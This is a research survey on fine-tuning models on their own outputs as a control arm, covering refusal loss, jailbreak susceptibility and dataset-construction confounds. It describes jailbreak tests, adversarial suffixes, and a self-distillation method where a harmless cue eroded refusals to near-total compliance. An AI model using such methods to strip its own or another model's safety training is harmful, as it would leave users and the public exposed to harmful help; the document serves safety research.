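This noise is unlikely to explain the large gap between the own-output arm and the other arm, since the gap appeared on both datasets with five seeds each. But it could explain the small changes on Dolly, where there was a slight gain after one epoch and a slight loss later. If the own-output runs vary as much as in the extreme case, even an average over five seeds is uncertain by several points in either direction.

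A small change in safety can also look like a gain or a loss depending on the judge. In a follow-up from the same research group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca. They scored its replies with the SORRY-Bench judge, which measures whether the model complied, and with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that measures whether the reply is harmful. Between the first and fifth epochs, compliance rose overall while harmfulness fell.

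Measured safety can also depend on which harmful requests are used in the test. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the resulting model was safer than the starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests, even though the same judge scored both. Fraser and colleagues used one judge and one benchmark, so the small differences they found could easily depend on those choices.

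### Larger models and harder requests

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) studied whether training on answers from several models is better than training on answers from one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct each on its own answers to about 13,500 Dolly questions, and trained other copies of both models on the human answers to the same questions. The study therefore includes two own-output arms, though it was not designed to isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

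The models generated their answers with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The training used LoRA for three epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005, two and a half times the rate in Fraser and colleagues' experiment.

Schaffelder and Gatt gave each model a plain test of 886 harmful requests and a harder test of 1,120 prompts. The harder test combined 40 of the requests with each of 28 published jailbreak prompts, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies with a score of 4 or 5, and the last two columns split the total change in percentage points.

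| Model and test | Starting model | Own answers | Human answers | Change with own answers | Further change with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain | 1.25 | 3.86 | 47.22 | +2.61 | +43.36 |
| 70B, plain | 5.45 | 5.90 | 23.70 | +0.45 | +17.80 |
| 8B, jailbreak | 38.03 | 66.28 | 54.47 | +28.25 | −11.81 |
| 70B, jailbreak | 14.06 | 21.89 | 48.39 | +7.83 | +26.50 |

The plain test is consistent with Fraser and colleagues' result. Nearly all of the increase appears only after training on human answers, and the 70B model trained on its own answers differs from the starting model by about four replies out of 886.

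The 8B model's results on the jailbreak test are very different. Training on its own answers raised its rate of harmful responses by 28 points, and the copy trained on human answers was less harmful than the copy trained on the model's own. From this test alone, we would conclude that fine-tuning itself reduces safety. For the 70B model, however, training on its own answers accounts for less than a quarter of the total increase.

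A rise of 28 points is about three times the largest spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, so it is unlikely to be noise. Its exact size is less certain because Schaffelder and Gatt report one figure for each arm, without repeat runs. The 1,120 prompts also reuse the same 40 requests and 28 jailbreaks, so they provide much less independent information than 1,120 unrelated prompts would.

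Fraser and colleagues could not have detected a loss of this kind because they used only the basic wording of SORRY-Bench's requests, not the versions with different writing styles and persuasion techniques. A model they trained on its own outputs may have kept refusing plain requests but become easier to persuade.

Another sign that training on its own answers changed the 8B model is that its writing became slightly more predictable. Schaffelder and Gatt measured this using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty, and higher when the text is less expected. The starting model had an average perplexity of 1.30 on its own replies and 1.26 on those of the own-output arm. We would expect this decrease after training on answers sampled at a low temperature with truncation.

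After training on its own outputs, the model was also worse at predicting human text, with an average perplexity of 11.04 compared with 8.33 before training. The 70B model's perplexity barely changed, from 5.94 to 5.86. The model whose perplexity changed more also lost more of its resistance to jailbreaks, but two models are too few to establish a connection.

### Are other models' answers as harmless as a model's own?

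Schaffelder and Gatt also trained Llama on answers from other models. One copy of the 8B model trained on a mixture, with a quarter of the answers its own and the rest from three other small models. Its rate on plain requests was 2.05%, slightly lower than the own-output arm's 3.86%. Five copies of the 70B model trained on answers from a different Llama model or from a mixture of models. Their rates on plain requests ranged from 1.92% to 7.72%, compared with 5.45% for the starting model.

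In Schaffelder and Gatt's study, safety on plain requests depended mainly on whether a human or a model had written the training answers. It made little difference whether that model was the one being trained. This doesn't fit well with Fraser and colleagues' Alpaca result, in which answers from another model, text-davinci-003, were far more damaging than Llama's own. However, text-davinci-003 is much older than the models Schaffelder and Gatt used, most of which were modern chat models whose answers may resemble Llama's.

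The perplexity figures support this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from the other small models and 7.04 on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human answers shift a model's outputs further and so make it forget superficial safety training. Researchers measuring the effect of unfamiliar text should therefore choose the source of their comparison text carefully, because both arms may look safe if it comes from a very similar model.

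The explanation fits the jailbreak results less well. For the 70B model, the own-output arm had the lowest rate of the seven fine-tuned versions, with the others ranging from 28.75% to 64.10%. But for the 8B model, the own-output arm was the worst of three, behind the mixture (59.44%) and the human answers (54.47%), even though its training text was by far the most familiar.

The arms also differed in answer length. The 8B model's own answers averaged 248 tokens and the human answers 79, so the own-output arm trained on about three times as much text. That makes its small loss of safety on plain requests more impressive, but it could also have contributed to the larger loss on jailbreaks.

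### Harmful replies that are of little use

The gap on plain requests depends heavily on how we count harmful replies. Schaffelder and Gatt also had the judge rate the quality of each reply from 1 to 5. On plain requests, the 8B model trained on its own outputs averaged 4.92, and the copy trained on human answers averaged 2.79. One of the human-trained model's replies was a long, repetitive list that made little sense, and it received the highest score for harmfulness and the lowest for quality.

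They then counted the replies that scored at least 4 on both scales. For the 8B model on plain requests, the own-output arm and the human-trained copy each produced 35.4% of all such replies. Given the harmfulness rates, that is about 34 replies each, compared with 11 from the starting model. The human-trained copy had given about 418 harmful replies, so more than 90% of them missed this quality threshold. The 43-point gap between the two arms disappears under this stricter count.

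On the jailbreak test, the copy trained on the model's own answers looks even worse by the stricter count. About 57% of its replies were both harmful and high-quality, compared with 35% for the starting model and 20% for the copy trained on human answers.

The human-trained model still stopped refusing hundreds of requests, so it had not kept its safety training. A model that tries to help and fails has lost its refusals just as much as one that succeeds. The number of requests a model stops refusing is therefore the better measure for studying why refusals break down, though the quality of its replies matters more for studying how dangerous the fine-tuned model is.

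The quality ratings may also understate the quality of the human-trained model's replies. In a separate test, Schaffelder and Gatt had the same judge rate news summaries, and it scored those written by people about one point lower than those written by models. Replies in the style of Dolly's short human answers may have lost points for similar reasons. The judge's harmfulness scores are also unreliable for low-quality text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions until it answered harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

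### Evidence from rewritten and filtered answers

Some other studies come close to an own-output arm, but add something that changes the training signal. (Researchers also use own-output arms to study whether training data can pass on hidden traits, but those experiments don't focus on refusals.)

Yang and colleagues tested their method, in which a model rewrites the reference answers in its own words, on 2,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly. They counted a reply as safe if it contained typical refusal phrases. The starting model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave unsafe replies to 0.2% of plain harmful requests. After training on the original answers, that rate rose to 13.5% for Alpaca and 18.3% for Dolly, but with the rewritten answers it was below 4% for both.

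They also added adversarial suffixes, strings of text meant to stop a model from refusing. With these suffixes, the starting model's rate was 11.2%. Training on Alpaca raised it to 47.3% with the original answers and 13.9% with the rewritten ones, and training on Dolly raised it to 73.5% and 27.3%. So a model can train on text in its own words without the large loss of jailbreak resistance seen in Schaffelder and Gatt's 8B model, at least with a small dataset and a different kind of attack.

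*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a study of how much models forget when they learn a new task. Each starting model answered every training question five times, and the researchers then trained one copy on the model's own correct answers. They trained another copy on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They then measured the average drop in score across several other tests, two of which concerned safety.

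For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the results depended on the task. After training on instruction following, the average drop was 6.9 points with the model's own answers and 26.2 with the larger model's. After training on general knowledge questions, the model's own answers led to the larger drop, 34.6 points compared with 28.9. On an arithmetic task, the drops were nearly equal, at 25.3 points with the model's own answers and 24.2 with the larger model's.

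Chen and colleagues don't report the safety scores separately, but the general knowledge result makes it likely that they fell. The average covers five tests. If the two safety scores had not changed, the other three (instruction following, arithmetic and harder mathematics) would have had to drop by about 58 points each. A model with 1 billion parameters is unlikely to have scored high enough on all three to fall that far.

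This experiment is an imperfect own-output control because keeping only correct answers pushes the model toward such answers. Chen and colleagues also trained the small models at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times the rate Fraser and colleagues used. When they reduced it to 0.00001, the models trained on their own answers forgot less but also learned less of the new task.

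## Why can a model still change when it is trained on its own outputs?

A model trained on its own outputs can change because random updates may move it away from its original behaviour faster than training pulls it back. Training also constrains the model only on the prompts in the dataset, so its behaviour on other prompts can shift without raising the loss. Researchers have seen both kinds of change, though some similar experiments found almost none.

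### Qwen3-32B gets worse at following instructions

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers to prompts from Tulu3, a broad public collection of chat and instruction-following data. They sampled the answers at temperature 1.0 and changed nothing else, so on average the data matched the model's own probabilities. The model's score still fell on IF-eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. According to Thinking Machines, this happens at any practical learning rate above zero.

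Even when all the training data for Qwen3-8B were chat answers it had written itself, its IF-eval score ended below the original 85%. The paper shows the fall in a graph without giving figures. The learning rate came from experiments with internal company documents, which included a similar run on a smaller model, but the paper doesn't state its value.

Thinking Machines propose that sampling noise moves the weights a little, even though the average update is zero. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the data, so the rest of the training is off-policy and the mismatch grows. They suggest that errors then build up over long answers, as they do when a model is trained on another model's text. After an early mistake, the model has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training data.

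This explains why the copy changes at all, but not why it keeps getting worse. The fixed answers still come from the starting model, so training on them should pull the copy back toward it. The copy can keep drifting only where that pull is weak. The pull could be weak against changes that barely affect the loss on Tulu3 prompts, or in text the copy writes after a mistake, which the dataset doesn't cover.

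The effect of the learning rate schedule fits this account. When Thinking Machines lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, the score eventually stopped falling but did not recover before training ended. If the pull toward the starting point is weak, the weights return slowly, and the learning rate can reach zero before they get there.

On-policy distillation provides the missing correction. The copy writes new answers throughout training, and a frozen teacher assigns probabilities to each token, so the copy gets feedback on the text it produces, including its mistakes. Thinking Machines used this method on the copy of Qwen3-8B that had trained on company documents and some of its own chat answers, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The IF-eval score rose from 79% to 83%. But most of the damage to that copy probably came from the documents, so we can't tell from the repair what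 went wrong when Qwen3-32B trained only on its own answers.

### Similar training that did little harm

Researchers studying why training on other models' answers damages a model also trained several models on their own answers for comparison. In one version, the models answered normally. In the other, a system prompt told them to talk like a pirate, and the researchers removed that prompt before training. Neither version did much harm to the models' abilities, except that pirate training lowered scores on the instruction-following test, because talking like a pirate breaks some of the style rules that the test checks.

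The pirate result is more surprising, because the model got hardly any worse at mathematics even though the answers were off-policy from the first step and pushed it consistently in one direction. So off-policy data don't necessarily make a model less capable, and Thinking Machines' explanation must depend on more than the data being off-policy.

The experiments in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* used Qwen3-32B, the same model that Thinking Machines tested. Training Qwen3-32B on answers written by Anthropic's Claude lowered its score on a science test. Mixing in Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic instructions from the start of training prevented most of that loss, and the model still learned the behaviour that Claude's answers were meant to teach.

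When the researchers added Qwen's answers only afterwards, the science score recovered but the new behaviour faded. By then, the answers came from an earlier version of the model, so training on them moved the model back toward that version and undid some of what it had recently learned. The same effect should limit drift in an own-output arm.

Zhang and colleagues also found little damage in their larger models. After Qwen3-30B-Instruct was trained on its own solutions to programming problems, its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and other coding tests all stayed within about two points of the originals. The learning rate peaked at 0.000005, a quarter of the rate in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, although rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable.

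### What could reconcile these results?

The learning rate probably explains some of the disagreement. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reports that when a model is fine-tuned for a specialized subject, a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the loss of general abilities but does not always prevent it. Chen and colleagues saw less forgetting at a lower rate when models trained on their own correct answers. But Thinking Machines saw a decline at every practical rate, so the learning rate may affect how large the decline is more than whether it occurs.

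The number of weights being trained may also matter. The pirate experiment mainly used LoRA. Thinking Machines treated LoRA as an alternative to their usual method in the document experiments, so their run on Qwen3-32B probably updated all the weights. Biderman et al. (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA preserves abilities outside the training subject better than full fine-tuning does. They also found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times as high as in typical LoRA settings, which means the changes were spread over many more directions.

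LoRA doesn't prevent the problem entirely. When Thinking Machines used it to teach Qwen3-8B their company documents, the model learned less and still became worse at following instructions.

The difference in tests may be more important than either of these. The researchers who trained models on their own answers used 200 problems from each test. A score of 85% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of three or four points would be hard to detect. In the same setup, even training on unfamiliar text from other models left instruction-following scores mostly intact, so we wouldn't expect training on the models' own text to change them much. Training on other models' answers did the clearest damage on mathematics problems that need long reasoning, and Thinking Machines didn't report results on such problems for their own-output run.

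The experiments also used different prompts. Alpaca consists mainly of short everyday requests, while Tulu3 covers a wider range of tasks. Small errors can build up more in longer answers, but none of these experiments varied only the prompts. To find out which difference matters, researchers could train Qwen3-32B on its own answers to both sets of prompts, with and without LoRA, and run the same tests on every resulting model.

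### Changes on prompts outside the training data

Zhang and colleagues trained one of their smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on its own answers to programming problems, each with a system message asking for a Python solution in a code block. The model then behaved differently on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, which were not in its training data. It often wrote a code block without giving the final number, and its score on the 2024 problems fell from 4.7% to 0.3%. The model was already poor at these problems, so the change in the form of its answers is more informative than the fall in score.

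The model's general knowledge score barely changed (68.4% before and 68.3% after), and its scores on the other coding tests improved. It kept most of its abilities but began applying a habit from the training prompts where it didn't belong. The sampler's low temperature and truncation may have strengthened that habit, so noise may not be the only cause.

Another group of researchers studied this kind of change systematically, using a method they call behaviour-compatible training. They start with a model that behaves one way on the training prompts and another way on a separate set of test prompts. They then reinforce the model's existing behaviour on the training prompts and check whether it carries over to the test prompts, a change they call transfer.

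For example, a model's prompts may include a tag that specifies the language of its answer. Every training prompt has the English tag, and the model answers in English. On these prompts, a model that follows the tag behaves the same as one that always answers in English. They differ only when a test prompt has the Spanish tag. If the trained model answers that prompt in English, it has stopped following the tag, although no training example rewarded it for ignoring it.

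The researchers mostly used a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. They compared self-distillation, SFT on another model's answers and two forms of reinforcement learning, using the same learning rate, batch size, LoRA rank and number of steps for each. SFT on another model's answers caused transfer most often, but self-distillation sometimes caused it too. To exclude broken models, the researchers counted a change as transfer only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

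The wording of the prompts had a large effect. Transfer was most common when each prompt stated a rule with two branches and a flag selected one of them. The flag had the same value throughout training, and afterwards the model often followed that branch regardless of the flag. Self-distillation worked noticeably better in a group of these settings than in matching ones where the prompt specified only one behaviour. When a tag in the training prompts selected English, French or German at random, the model had to keep reading the tag, and it later answered correctly in Spanish.

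Other results are harder to explain. Training on English answers made the model ignore a request for Spanish, but training on Spanish answers didn't make it ignore a request for English. A model trained to mention plants kept mentioning them when asked to mention animals, whereas a model trained to mention elephants mentioned cats when asked to.

The researchers also repeated several settings ten times, changing the order of the training examples each time. In some settings, the number of steps before transfer varied so much that they suggest treating any single step count as uncertain by a factor of four. A single run on a model's own outputs could therefore stop just before a change that would appear in another run.

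### What this means for refusals

One setting, "harmful refusal", concerns safety directly. The starting model answers the training prompts, which are ordinary questions such as how to make a cake, and refuses the test prompts, which are harmful requests. Transfer would mean that the model had become helpful on every request, including the harmful ones.

When the training method is self-distillation, this setting is effectively an own-output arm. A model that always helps and a model that helps only with harmless requests would give the same answers to the training questions, so the data fit both equally well. The model could therefore in principle lose its refusals, even though every training answer is its own.

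The researchers give this setting as an example of their design, but their general findings pool many settings and don't report refusals separately, so they provide no harmfulness rate to compare with other own-output arms. Their other results suggest that transfer should be less likely here than in the flag settings. Transfer was much rarer when the training prompts didn't mention the behaviour required at test time, and ordinary questions don't mention refusing.

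This agrees with the direct tests of own-output training, in which models mostly kept refusing plainly worded harmful requests. Schaffelder and Gatt's 8-billion-parameter model became much easier to jailbreak after training on its own answers, which may be an example of partial transfer. The model still recognised openly harmful requests, but it may have become more inclined to help when a jailbreak prompt made the request less clear. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the sampling settings used to produce its answers could also have contributed.

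### Why a lower loss can't be the cause

Fine-tuning normally changes a model because the change lowers the loss. For instance, if a model occasionally misreads a language tag, ignoring the tag and always answering in English might help it predict English answers slightly better. The researchers considered this kind of explanation for transfer but ruled it out for self-distillation, where the starting model is already the best possible predictor of its own fresh answers and no change can lower the average loss.

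This argument depends on unaltered sampling. A model can also lower its loss by memorising a fixed set of answers, but there is no obvious reason why that would make it stop responding to tags.

The researchers' main alternative is regularisation, meaning a pressure toward simpler or smaller weights that acts regardless of the data. They illustrate it with linear regression. A small version of the idea uses a model with two weights, a and b:

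$$\hat y = a x + b f$$

Here x is an ordinary input, f is a flag that can be 0 or 1, and ŷ is the model's output. Suppose a is 2 and b is 5. For x = 3, the output is 6 with the flag off and 11 with it on. We now train the model on its own outputs, but only with the flag off, and add a small penalty on the size of the weights:

$$L = \sum_i (y_i - a x_i)^2 + \lambda\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The weight b drops out of the first term because f is always 0. Only the penalty still affects b, and it shrinks b to zero, while the data keep a close to 2. After training, the model gives nearly the same answers as before with the flag off, but about 6 instead of 11 with the flag on. Training has made the model ignore the flag, even though it already predicted the training data perfectly.

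A reader of the study compared the same effect to sagging. Training on real text keeps pulling the weights up against the penalty. Training on the model's own text pulls them only toward their starting values, so they should settle slightly below those values.

The example is less convincing for a large language model. A general pressure toward smaller weights should weaken every ability the training data don't use, including arithmetic and knowledge of science. The researchers saw no large loss of this sort, and they acknowledge that regularisation doesn't explain why the ability to read a flag should be lost first. Regularisation also doesn't obviously explain why English should replace Spanish but not the reverse.

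In a LoRA run, weight decay, the usual regularisation penalty, cannot explain the change, because it pulls the model back toward its starting point, where it still followed the flag. If regularisation is responsible, it must come from another source. One candidate is gradient noise, which Schmid and Murray found tends to push small networks toward flatter regions of the loss. That could weaken fragile behaviours before robust ones, but nobody has shown that it happens here.

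The researchers also suggest that a model may adopt a habit because it "saves work". If the tag in every prompt specifies English, always speaking English is easier than checking the tag each time. This fits the finding that mixing languages in training prevents transfer. But they can't explain how training would detect or reward the saved work, and they doubt that any short theory could predict all their results.

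### Is it only a general loss of instruction-following?

In an online discussion of the study, one reader pointed to the Thinking Machines result and proposed a simpler explanation. If training a model on its own outputs makes it worse at following instructions in general, ignoring a language tag may be one example of that decline. The researchers would then have noticed the decline only in the behavior they were examining.

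One result seemed to be evidence against this. Transfer still occurred when the researchers mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data, up to 90% of the total. The reader replied that these examples came from public datasets written by others. They were even further from the model's own writing than its own samples were, so they might not have protected its ability to follow instructions.

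In response, the researchers pointed to their runs at a learning rate of 0.00005. Transfer was common in those runs, but they didn't think scores on a general instruction-following test had fallen enough to explain it. They accepted that some runs at rates of 0.0005 or higher had done more damage than they would have liked. They tightened their definition of transfer so that a model also had to keep more than 90% of its scores on tests of difficult mathematics and instruction-following.

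Self-distillation looked more effective under the stricter rule because it had damaged the models' general abilities less than the other methods. If transfer were only a result of general decline, we would expect the rule to remove most cases. A broad loss of instruction-following therefore can't explain all of them.

The reader's explanation could still be partly right. The rule allows a model that originally scored 80% to fall to just above 72%, which leaves room for a real decline. A general test also averages over many kinds of instruction, so it could miss a model that had stopped following one kind altogether. Nor does a stable or lower score on an instruction-following test establish whether a model trained on its own outputs still refuses harmful requests.

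### When the change is an improvement

Training a model on its own outputs can also make it safer. Two students tested this on a copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, giving harmful or hostile answers even to questions unrelated to medicine. In each of ten rounds, they had the model answer 1,024 prompts and then trained it on its answers without checking them for safety.

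The share of coherent but misaligned answers fell from 17.5% to 13.5%, and the average alignment score rose from 55 to 63 out of 100. To check whether any change of this size would have helped, the students moved the adapter's weights by the same distance in three random directions. The share then stayed between 16.5% and 17.5%. This suggests the improvement came from a consistent signal rather than random movement.

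However, this evidence is weak because the students ran each condition once, on one model, and calculated each share from 400 answers to only eight questions. Even if all 400 answers were independent, the difference between 17.5% and 13.5% would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. The result was somewhat clearer in a separate experiment with a larger adapter on a mildly misaligned version, where the share fell from 10.2% to 5.8%. On a more severely misaligned version, the share rose from 15.2% to 19.0%, which chance could also explain.

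The students used the sampling settings that Zhang and colleagues had chosen for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a temperature of 1.6 with improbable tokens removed. These settings created a training signal that plain sampling would not have produced. They argue that the misaligned words were mostly improbable in the mildly affected model, so the sampler removed them and training made them even rarer. In the severely affected model, such words had become more probable, so they could remain in the sampled outputs.

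They supported this by measuring the probabilities of the first word after a prompt about historical dinner guests. The dictators' names they tracked had a combined probability of 0.23% in the mild version and 1.58% in the severe one. But they didn't show that the sampler removed these names in the mild version and kept them in the severe one. Because the method depends on altered sampling, we can't tell from this experiment whether answers sampled at temperature 1 would also make a misaligned model safer.

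### How to read a non-zero result

The own-output arm measures how the training procedure changes a model when the answers are the model's own. There is no reason to expect exactly zero change, so a change in this arm does not mean that the control has failed.

The result is specific to the prompts, training settings and tests used. Schaffelder and Gatt's smaller model, for example, changed little on plain requests but a great deal on jailbreaks, and neither figure measures the effect of fine-tuning in general.

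Lowering the learning rate until the own-output arm stops changing is useful for preserving the model, but it also changes the question the experiment answers. The other-source arm would probably change less at that rate too, so researchers would have to train both arms again before comparing them.

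## Which choices in building the dataset spoil the control?

An own-output arm is neutral only if its training answers are a fair sample of what the starting model would write in the context used in training. Any decision in building the dataset can break this match. Sometimes the cause is a default setting in the generation software or training code that the researchers never chose.

| Choice | Neutral setting | How a signal gets in otherwise |
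|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same ordinary questions in every arm | Refusals among the answers act as safety training |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, no truncation, one pass over each answer | The model grows more certain of its usual choices |
| Length limit | High enough that few answers reach it | Dropping or closing off long answers favours short ones |
| Filtering | None | Training favours whatever passes the filter |
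| System prompt and chat template | Identical at generation, training and test | The copy learns to act without an instruction as it did with one |
| Reasoning text | Kept, if the model wrote any | The answer loses the context that produced it |
| Author | The exact starting model | Another version's habits enter the data |

### Prompts that draw refusals

With ideal sampling, the expected update is zero for any prompt, including a harmful one. Most own-output arms depart from this ideal by sampling at a low temperature or training on each answer several times. If the model already refuses a request nearly every time, either departure makes it even more likely to refuse. The own-output arm then gets a little safety training, which the other-source arm lacks unless its answers also refuse those requests.

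Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B with plain SFT on 20 safe answers to harmful requests, and both models became slightly less likely to comply with other harmful requests. Those 20 answers were the whole dataset, so they would presumably have less effect if mixed with answers to thousands of ordinary questions.

Leaving out safety-related questions, as Fraser and colleagues did, removes most refusals but perhaps not all, since safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that look risky. If a model refused 1% of 14,624 questions and the human writers refused none, the two sets of answers would differ by about 146 refusals as well as in wording. Researchers can count and report the refusals in both sets.

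### Decoding settings and length limits

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found that even sampling at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.95 isn't close to neutral. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on the answers with LoRA, and repeated this for several rounds, each starting from the latest model. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token.

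The standard version of the loop trained on each answer twice. Sumit and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see how much each contributed. The table gives the share of entropy the model kept from one round to the next.

| Sampling | Two passes over each answer | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| No truncation | 85.6% | 100.3% |

Repetition did more damage than truncation, and without either, the entropy stayed flat, as the theory predicts. The runs without truncation used a single random seed. Training for one pass instead of two also halves the number of training steps, so the researchers also tried two passes over half of the answers. The model then kept 88.1%, which suggests that repetition has an effect beyond that of the amount of training.

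Truncation at 0.95 has a larger effect than it appears to. When the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95, the sampler always picks it. This was the case for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, because the model had become more certain.

By this standard, neither direct test of refusals after own-output training was neutral. Fraser and colleagues trained on each answer five times. Schaffelder and Gatt did so three times, and also used a low temperature and truncation. But we can't assume the effect Sumit and colleagues found would be the same size in these tests, because they used ten times Fraser and colleagues' learning rate and measured confidence and accuracy, not refusals.

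Even the run with flat entropy made the model underconfident on multiple-choice questions. After the researchers corrected the starting model's overconfidence, the fine-tuned model's average confidence was 7.3 points below its accuracy.

Testing the starting model at a lower temperature may not correct for sharpening afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a range of temperatures, and its score on the programming test stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. Training on its own reshaped samples had raised the score to 55.3%. Since no single test temperature reproduced that change, it is better to fix the sampling before training than to adjust the comparison later.

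Dropping answers that hit a length limit can skew the dataset toward refusals, because refusals tend to be short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stopped every answer at 256 tokens. Before fine-tuning, the limit cut off 12 of Phi-4's answers to their 20 harmful requests, but only one of Qwen3's. Qwen3 usually declined in a sentence or two, while Phi-4 often went on to suggest something safer. If researchers dropped the cut-off answers, most of Phi-4's remaining answers would be outright refusals. Keeping the cut-off answers without adding an end marker avoids this.

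A limit can also damage the prompts. Sumit and colleagues had to discard a Bangla extension of their study because a default setting in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, had removed the question from 75% of the prompts that included a passage. The same fault would be worse in an own-output arm if it occurred only during training, because the model would learn to give its answers without seeing the questions.

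### Filtering out refusals and errors

Researchers who want to study ordinary answers may filter refusals out of the dataset before training. This filter consistently pushes the own-output arm toward answering, so any loss of safety in that arm may come from the filter.

Dropping whole prompts still skews the dataset if the decision depends on the sampled response. Suppose a model refuses a borderline question half the time, and the researchers keep the question only when the model answers it. Across many such questions, the dataset contains only answers, though the model would refuse about half the time. The researchers could instead use one set of responses to choose the prompts, then sample a new set for training.

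The effect of removing refusals isn't always easy to predict, because removing some of them can make the trained model safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that models became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's refusals. When the researchers left out what they call "boundary" refusals and kept the simple ones, the jailbreak success rate, compared with its level before training, rose by only 7.0 points for Gemma-2-2B and fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B. This was a preliminary experiment on answers from a different model, but it shows that the kind of refusal matters as well as the number.

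Selecting answers by confidence also adds a signal. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of each round's answers that the model was most confident about, the model retained 83.0% of its entropy per round, compared with 88.1% when they kept a random half. This was a single run, but the direction makes sense because the filter selects the answers that were already most predictable.

### A cue that only the teacher sees

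Another signal arises if the model writes its answers under an instruction that is absent during training. The copy learns to behave without the instruction as the model behaved with it. This can happen by accident. For example, the standard chat format for Qwen2.5 inserts a system prompt that describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. If the generation software adds this prompt and the training code doesn't, the answers no longer match the training context. Fraser and colleagues list the system prompt and the prompt format among the factors they did not test.

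Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much a small difference in context can change a model. They gave Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-14B 20 harmful requests, which both models initially refused or answered safely. A copy of each model answered the requests with a short, harmless cue in its context, such as the word "Excellent". They then trained the same model, without the cue, toward the probabilities that the cued copy gave each token. After every update, they used the updated model both with and without the cue.

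Before training, adding "Excellent" to the prompt did not make either model more compliant. After repeated training with it, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. The cue "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests, raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%.

The increases were smaller when the model without the cue wrote the answers and the cued copy only supplied the probabilities. Compliance then reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". With the contrasting cue "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level, so the meaning of the cue has some influence.

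These figures describe roughly the worst point of each run, because the researchers chose the epoch with the highest combined score on two harmfulness tests, using a separate set of questions. They excluded models that gave too many broken answers. A comparison after a fixed number of steps could give lower rates. The chosen models did about as well as before on school mathematics and instruction following, so a general ability test would not have revealed the problem.

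The choice of prompts mattered too. In preliminary runs on randomly generated harmless prompts, the models did not become misaligned, though the researchers give no figures. When only 5 of the 20 prompts were harmful, three of the four combinations of model and training method still ended less safe than they began. A selected set of entirely harmless prompts could also make models less safe, so a dataset that looks harmless is not necessarily safe.

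With "Excellent" as the cue, the change in Qwen3's compliance on SORRY-Bench went up with each increase in model size, from a small fall at 0.6 billion parameters to a rise of 64 points at 32 billion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, so the same cue shifts their probabilities further. If so, a stray system prompt that did no visible harm in an own-output experiment on a small model could matter more on a large one.

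### Why would such a harmless cue weaken refusals?

When the researchers compared the trained models with the originals, the KL divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens often determine whether the model refuses, because an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. In the researchers' explanation, a cue can shift the probabilities of these tokens slightly, then shift them again when the updated model becomes the next teacher.

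This effect could add up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.90, a logit of about 2.2, and the cue lowers the logit by 0.1. After the student matches the teacher once, its refusal probability is 0.89. If the teacher is updated after each round and the cue has the same effect every time, the probability falls to 0.50 after 22 rounds. With a frozen teacher, the target would stay at 0.89 however long the training lasted.

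Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. Their cues either reduced the starting models' compliance or left it unchanged, and simply repeating a shift toward refusal should make a model safer. The cue's effect must therefore change during training, or involve small shifts that the compliance rate does not capture. The researchers also found that models trained for long enough start to produce nonsense or repeat the cue.

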